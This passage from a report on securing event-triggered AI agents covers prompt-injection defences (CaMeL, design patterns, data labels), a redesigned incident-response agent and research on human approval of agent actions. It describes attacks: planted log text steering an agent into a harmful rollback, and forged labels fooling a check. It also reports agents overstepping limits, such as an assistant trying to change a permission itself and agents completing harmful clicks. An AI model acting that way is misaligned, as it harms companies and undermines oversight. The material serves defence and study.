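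Fatmi explicitly states that Faramesh does not check whether the agent's intention is correct. If the policy permits a restart, Faramesh will permit it even if the diagnosis is wrong.

### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

Another approach is to arrange the agent's work so that outside text never helps determine what the agent does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs that follow, to different degrees, the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with consequences.

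| Pattern | How it works | In an event-triggered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and does not see their results | The event's text can still influence the pick |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading outside text | Suits account setup, but nobody can plan a whole fault search in advance |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each item and returns a restricted answer | A hostile log entry can't change how the model reads the others |
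| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | The planning model never sees the notes field |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that ordinary software runs | The program can exist before the event arrives |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes text from the model's input once the model no longer needs it | The notes field is gone before the model writes to the manager |

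*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the fifth pattern into a working system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks the system to send Bob the notes from the last meeting. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts Bob's address and sends the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a policy before the email goes out. A request in the notes for the user's contracts can't add a step, because the program is already written. If the notes contain a false address for Bob, the policy check can detect that it came from an untrusted document.

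On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, a modest drop from the 84% that an unprotected agent completed. The guarantee covers which tools run and where data goes, but not whether what the second model reads is true, so a hostile document can still produce a misleading summary.

#### What replaces the user's request?

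CaMeL relies on a trusted user request, which an event-triggered run doesn't have. The event payload arrives where that request would, but it can't replace it because part of the payload may come from a stranger. The standing instructions are the better substitute because someone at the company wrote them before the event occurred.

This works very well for the new-starter agent. The model can write the program once, when the maker publishes the agent, and the business owner can examine it before any employee's record arrives. The program might look up the job title in an agreed table, create the account and add the groups. The second model could read the notes field and return one project from a list, or "none". A note about payroll's office move could then put Jonas Weber in the wrong project group, but never in Payroll-Staff unless someone had put that group on the list. This is safer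 than having a model make a new plan for each record, although it makes the agent a conventional workflow with one model call.

Copilot Studio's default payload delivers the author's instruction and the database row together, so a CaMeL-like design would need to deliver them separately.

An investigation is harder to plan in advance, because the second query depends on what the first one returned, and the useful clue may be in text that a customer typed. The company could write a fixed program for each kind of alert, which would handle familiar faults and miss new ones. It could let the model plan from trusted fields only, such as the error code and the time, but the model would then miss clues such as an apostrophe in the customer's surname. Or it could let outside text influence what the agent reads, but not what anyone changes. The last option gives up part of CaMeL's guarantee but seems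 the most practical, because an agent has to follow clues to investigate.

#### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's record of who may see each value could also address the leak into tickets. If every line from the payment service's log carried the label "the eight payment engineers", software could block the agent from copying a line into a ticket that 300 people can read, even if the agent didn't recognise the password in it.

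Shah and Kathrotia describe several systems that use such labels, including FIDES and RTBAS. FIDES gives the model a placeholder instead of a sensitive result, so the model can pass the result along without reading it. RTBAS uses models to work out which information each action depends on. On the AgentDojo benchmark, RTBAS prevented every targeted attack and completed only slightly fewer tasks.

Labels tend to spread, however. If a summary of 50 log entries takes the strictest label of any of them, one entry with text from a customer makes the whole summary untrusted, and one with a password that only eight people may see restricts the summary to those eight. After a few steps, the agent may have nothing it can put in a ticket. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim. Software also has to attach the labels, because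 text can imitate them. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line that imitated a label of origin caused a simple check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by linking each result to the tool call that produced it.

### Redesigning the production-exception agent

The redesign has an investigator that can't repair anything and a repair service that can't read logs. The investigator is a model with read-only tools, a token for one event and telemetry without known passwords. It may follow any clue it likes. When it finishes, it fills in a form with five fields:

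- the affected service, which software copies from the alert
- a cause, from a list of 12
- the suspected release, which must exist in the company's release records
- references to up to five log entries
- a proposed repair, from the list below

The form has no free-text fields. An engineer who opens the ticket can follow a reference to a log entry only if their own permissions allow it. The investigator can also write a full explanation, but it goes to a store that only the eight payment engineers can open.

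The repair service is ordinary software with no model in it. It has its own identity and holds the only credentials that can change the live system. It can do five things:

- restart one copy of a service
- add up to two copies
- return to the previous release, if the current one is less than 24 hours old
- switch off one of eight optional features
- wake the on-call engineer

Suppose the payment service loses access to its database at 02:10. The investigator finds "database password, version 6" in the error message and sees that the current version is 7. It chooses "outdated password" as the cause and proposes a restart, which would load the new password. The repair service confirms that the alert is still active and that it hasn't restarted the payment service in the past hour. It then restarts one copy and watches the errors for ten minutes. If they continue, it wakes the engineer.

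| Failure | With the redesign |
|---|---|
| Planted text recommends installing the attacker's software | Stopped, because the repair list has no such action |
| The agent runs a dangerous command on a harmless log | Stopped, because the investigator has no tool for commands |
| The agent quotes a password in the ticket | Stopped for ordinary tickets, but the restricted explanation may still contain it |
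| Another agent trusts planted text because it appears in a colleague's report | Mostly stopped, because only values from the form reach the other agent |
| An attacker causes one restart after another | Limited to one an hour |
| The report leaves out a break-in | Remains |
| A wrong diagnosis leads to a permitted but harmful repair | Remains |

The redesign also makes the agent less useful. If the five repairs suit 24 of the 40 incidents a day, an engineer has to handle the other 16. The company can add repairs, but anyone who can mislead the investigator can use those too.

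The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. Suppose release 418 closes a security hole in the payment service. An attacker who wants to reopen it sends requests that fail and that contain text attributing the failures to release 418. The investigator proposes returning to the previous release. Release 418 is six hours old, and the repair service's rules allow the rollback, so it goes ahead. This reopens the hole without any credential leaking or any component exceeding its permissions.

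A check that doesn't rely on the diagnosis would catch some of these cases. The repair service could run the old release beside the new one, send both the same traffic and compare the errors. If both fail equally, release 418 isn't the cause. But a security fix often works by rejecting hostile requests, so the attacker's requests might fail only on the new release, and the comparison would support the false diagnosis. The company could instead mark security releases so the repair service never reverses them, but this works only if engineers remember to mark every one. It could also take this repair off the automatic list and page an engineer whenever the investigator proposes it.

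## When should a person approve, and does approval work?

If the company takes the rollback off the automatic list, the repair service has to ask an engineer for approval at 02:25, when she may well be asleep. A chat assistant can show its user a button, but an unattended run has to find an approver, reach that person on another device and match the answer to the right action.

### Asking someone who isn't in the session

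Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for this. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, wrote it for cases such as a bank teller checking a customer's identity or a shopper approving a payment by phone. For the rollback it would work like this:

1. The repair service proves its own identity to the company's authorisation server and sends a request. The request identifies one approver and the access the service wants. It can also include a short message for the approver's screen and a preferred expiry time.
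2. The server checks the request and replies immediately with a request number and the time at which it expires.
3. The server sends a prompt to the engineer's phone. She proves who she is, then approves or declines.
4. The repair service gets the result in one of three ways, which the company chooses when it registers the service. It can ask the server repeatedly (by default every five seconds), wait for a notification and then collect the token, or have the server deliver the token directly.
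5. If the engineer approved, the service receives an access token and the request number stops working. If she declined or the time ran out, it receives an error.
6. The service presents the token to the deployment system, which carries out the rollback.

The token represents the engineer, so a person's rights can again limit what the software does, as in delegate mode.

A plain OAuth scope such as "deploy" doesn't give her enough detail to judge the request. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* describes how Auth0, which sells identity software, adds structured details to the prompt, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. For the rollback, these could be the service, the current release and the release to restore. But Auth0 checks only that the details are of a permitted type, so the deployment system has to compare them with what the repair service asks it to do. It also has to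 refuse a second rollback, because the token may be reusable even though the request number is not. In Fernandez and colleagues' sample response, the token lasts two minutes, which is long enough for software to repeat the instruction.

An outsider who can trigger events can also trigger approval prompts, and an engineer who gets 30 in a night may approve one just to stop them. The standard's defence is a secret code that the user gives the software before each request. The code doesn't suit an unattended agent, because nobody is there to enter it and the software must not store it. The company would have to limit the number of prompts instead.

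### When nobody replies

Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* says that users can approve a background agent's request at their convenience. In Auth0's CIBA flow, though, a request expires after at most 300 seconds. That may suit an on-call engineer, but not the head of HR operations, who could be in a meeting all morning.

An agent inbox suits slower decisions. In the talk Sequoia Capital published, Chase showed LangChain's prototype, which lists the runs waiting for a person. The person can approve or reject an action, edit it, answer the agent's question, or send the agent back to an earlier step. The software saves each run's state, so a run can wait a second or a day. The facts may change in the meantime, so the software should check them again before acting on an old approval.

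Someone still has to decide in advance what happens if no answer comes. Silence should never count as approval, because an attacker who controls when an event occurs could trigger it while the approver is asleep. The request can go to a second approver, and if that person doesn't answer either, the agent needs a safe way to continue or stop. For example, the new-starter agent could create the standard account without adding it to the payroll group. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's coding agent ends the run after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, if it has no interface for asking a person.

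### What an approval has to fix

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permission itself instead of filing a request.

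Vuppala then describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to the usage dashboard of a customer called Acme. She confirms exactly what the assistant will submit, and a designated approver later decides whether she gets access. The table applies the terms of her confirmation to the rollback.

| What the approval fixes | Emily's request | The rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Submit one request for access | Restore the previous release |
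| Target | The Acme usage dashboard | The live payment service |
| Values | Emily's account, viewing only | From release 418 to 417 |
| Expiry | Lapses if unused | Lapses at 02:40 |
| Single use | The system accepts it once, and an identical retry returns the same tracking number | One rollback |
| Proof of a person | A signed-in session, or a passkey tap or biometric check if the risk is higher | The engineer's tap on a hardware key |

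If the dashboard or the level of access changes, Emily has to confirm again. The last row matters because the record is worthless if an agent can give its own approval.

After the approver signs off, a separate service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the workflow record rather than from the agent's output. It also checks that Emily still works on the Acme account and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. Only this service can change permissions, so the agent would fail if it tried to change them directly. In an event-triggered run, there is no user like Emily to confirm anything, so the approver's decision also has to take the place of the user's confirmation.

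IBM announced a commercial version with Auth0 and the key maker Yubico in March 2026. Routine actions go ahead without approval. A high-risk action, such as a $500,000 transfer, triggers a CIBA request to a named person, who approves it by tapping a hardware key. The tap is good evidence that the person was present, but it can't show that they read the request.

### Which actions should wait for a person?

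*Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a system for supervising agents, requires approval for any action that is irreversible, potentially harmful, or likely to affect other people significantly. Sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, but an ordinary web search does not. Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers can review and reverse those edits with version control.

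Applied to the two hypothetical agents, reversibility, reach and value might give these rules:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach and value | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a standard account | Yes, in a minute | One person | No |
| Add someone to the payroll group | The membership, but not what they have read | Everyone's salary | Yes |
| Order one laptop | Usually, until it ships | £1,000 | No, within the daily limit |
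| Email a candidate's private address | No | Someone outside the company | Yes |
| Restart one copy of a service | Nothing lasting to undo | A few seconds of slower service | No |
| Restore an older release | Yes, but not a break-in that happens meanwhile | Every customer | Yes |

An administrator can undo both the payroll access and the rollback in the software, but may not be able to undo their consequences. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to consider what could happen before anyone notices.

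The agent shouldn't decide when to ask for approval. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on tasks in which the last click would cause harm. When asked whether to stop, models that reason before answering answered yes for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless versions. Yet the agents often went ahead. In 81–87% of one model's harmful runs, the agent had written down the conflict, for instance that a patient booked for an MRI scan had a pacemaker. Magentic-UI uses a model to decide whether to ask for approval and gives it the history of the run, where planted text might influence the decision. A fixed list of actions that need approval, kept outside the model, doesn't have this weakness.

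The list also determines how much work the reviewers have. Suppose the company's agents handle 600 events a day, each leading to one action, and a careful review takes 90 seconds:

- Reviewing everything takes 600 × 90 = 54,000 seconds, or 15 hours a day.
- Reviewing one in twenty takes 30 × 90 = 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes.

The first would keep two people busy full-time. The second fits into one person's day, but nobody reviews the other 570 actions before they run, so the rule has to pick the right 30.

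### How well do people review?

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the company's agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

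Nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers, so they had less to lose than an engineer working on a live system. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automated check that it was making the default. But the company's usage data are consistent with the result, as users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts, however, so people do seem to pay attention when they are judging a whole course of action.

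Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps reviewers. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and split the volunteers between four kinds of prompt. The simplest described only the next action. Another added the user's original instructions and a complete log. The researchers' own design used the same facts as the log but connected them to state what the action would result in. In their example, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

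In Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. (A third group had help from an automated reviewer.)

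| Study and condition | Reviewers | Unwanted actions among those tested | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simple prompt | 20 | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 20 | Half | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 20 | Half | 75.8% |
| Yan, approve every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
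| Yan, standing rules | 35 | 7 of 18 | 39.6% |

The people in the two smaller studies constantly saw unwanted requests, which probably kept them alert. In a company where one request in a hundred is harmful, the results may be closer to Anthropic's. It is also uncertain whether the consequence statement works better than the log, since its adjusted advantage was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Replacing the simple prompt with the log produced a larger gain, but raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39.

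Yan's result raises doubts about standing authorisation. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, against 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which actions they saw, and some of the unwanted actions, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, were fairly harmless. Still, a business owner who answers "ask me" to every question about the new-starter agent hasn't yet decided which actions to authorise.

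Frequent approval prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, is older and more mixed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of which came with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% otherwise. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites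 a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if correcting it took extra effort.

However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, all of which had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. An on-call engineer reviewing her own service may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers, but the company shouldn't assume she will, because the radiologists were experts too.

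Suppose six of the actions in the 600-event example are harmful. Someone who reviews all 600 makes most decisions after the 50th prompt and, at the 5% catch rate, would stop about 0.3 harmful actions a day. If a rule picks out 30 actions, including five of the harmful ones, a reviewer who catches 17% would stop about 0.85 a day. Reviewing fewer actions stops more harmful ones in this example, but about five of the six still go ahead.

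A company can measure how often its reviewers approve harmful requests by occasionally adding fake ones that trigger no action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases that are known to be wrong. It also recommends making sure reviewers know they may override the system and are not penalised in their careers if their refusals slow the work. Legal requirements for human oversight will achieve little if reviewers have a target of 200 approvals an hour.

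#### Could another model do the reviewing?

In an experiment by Anthropic, the company's automated check, a second model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the commands. These included 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the check had missed, so adding their refusals raised the total only to 89.6%.

Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted commands. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The company says the check is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

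The check also compares each action with the user's own messages, and an event-triggered run has none. If the software delivers the event payload as a user message, as Copilot Studio does, a check like this could treat planted text as the user's request. As with CaMeL, the standing instructions would have to replace the user's messages.

### What the approver sees

When the engineer's phone rings at 02:25, she might read that release 418 is causing payments to fail and that restoring 417 will fix it. If the agent is repeating a diagnosis that an attacker planted in the logs, her approval gives the attacker what they wanted, even if the action, target and expiry are exact and she proves her presence with a hardware key.

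Anthropic's automated check doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. A tired engineer can't easily ignore a persuasive explanation, so the approval prompt should lead with facts from sources other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues take the action, file and recipient from a recorder that never relies on the agent's account. For the rollback, the release records could show that 418 contains a security fix, and the monitoring system could show that all the failing requests come from three addresses. Either fact should make the engineer suspicious.

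Sending her the raw logs instead would not solve the problem, because they contain the planted text. If she needs to see a log line, the prompt should mark which parts an outsider could have written. Auth0 limits the message that accompanies a CIBA request to 64 characters, so facts like these have to go in the structured details.

The software that assembles the facts can also fail. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest. Even when the screen showed a correct statement, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in which the problem depended on a chain of steps, the same number as with the plain log.

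### Reviewing outcomes afterwards

Some people in the industry want to give up most approvals. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at the network company Extreme Networks, argues that people should instead check outcomes and whether the agent stayed within its limits. In its first example, an agent repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. and an engineer reviews every change in the morning. In the second, an agent working at 4 a.m. also makes three wider changes that the log doesn't flag, and the engineer assumes all is well.

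If a person reviews actions afterwards, nobody has to wake up to approve them, and the reviewer can see whether the repair worked, which an approver can only guess. The reviewer can also notice patterns by comparing cases. A facilities assistant in the payroll group would stand out in a list of the week's new accounts, but might be missed in a single request at 16:02 on a busy Monday. But as the 4 a.m. example shows, the reviewer needs a complete record that the agent can't edit.

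However, some actions cannot be undone. Jonas Weber had payroll access for 63 days before the auditor noticed. A weekly review would have cut that to seven days at most, but he could have copied everyone's salary data in the first hour. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies how agents can repair harm they have already caused, such as the harm from sending a spam email. An agent can send an apology or a correction, but the recipients have still read the first message. Anthropic has more to gain than most from fewer approval prompts, yet it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

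The company can delay some actions to allow time for review. The new-starter agent could schedule membership of sensitive groups to begin at noon on the next working day, and someone in HR could check the list that morning. The rollback of a failing payment service can't wait until noon, so it still needs an engineer who is awake at 02:25.
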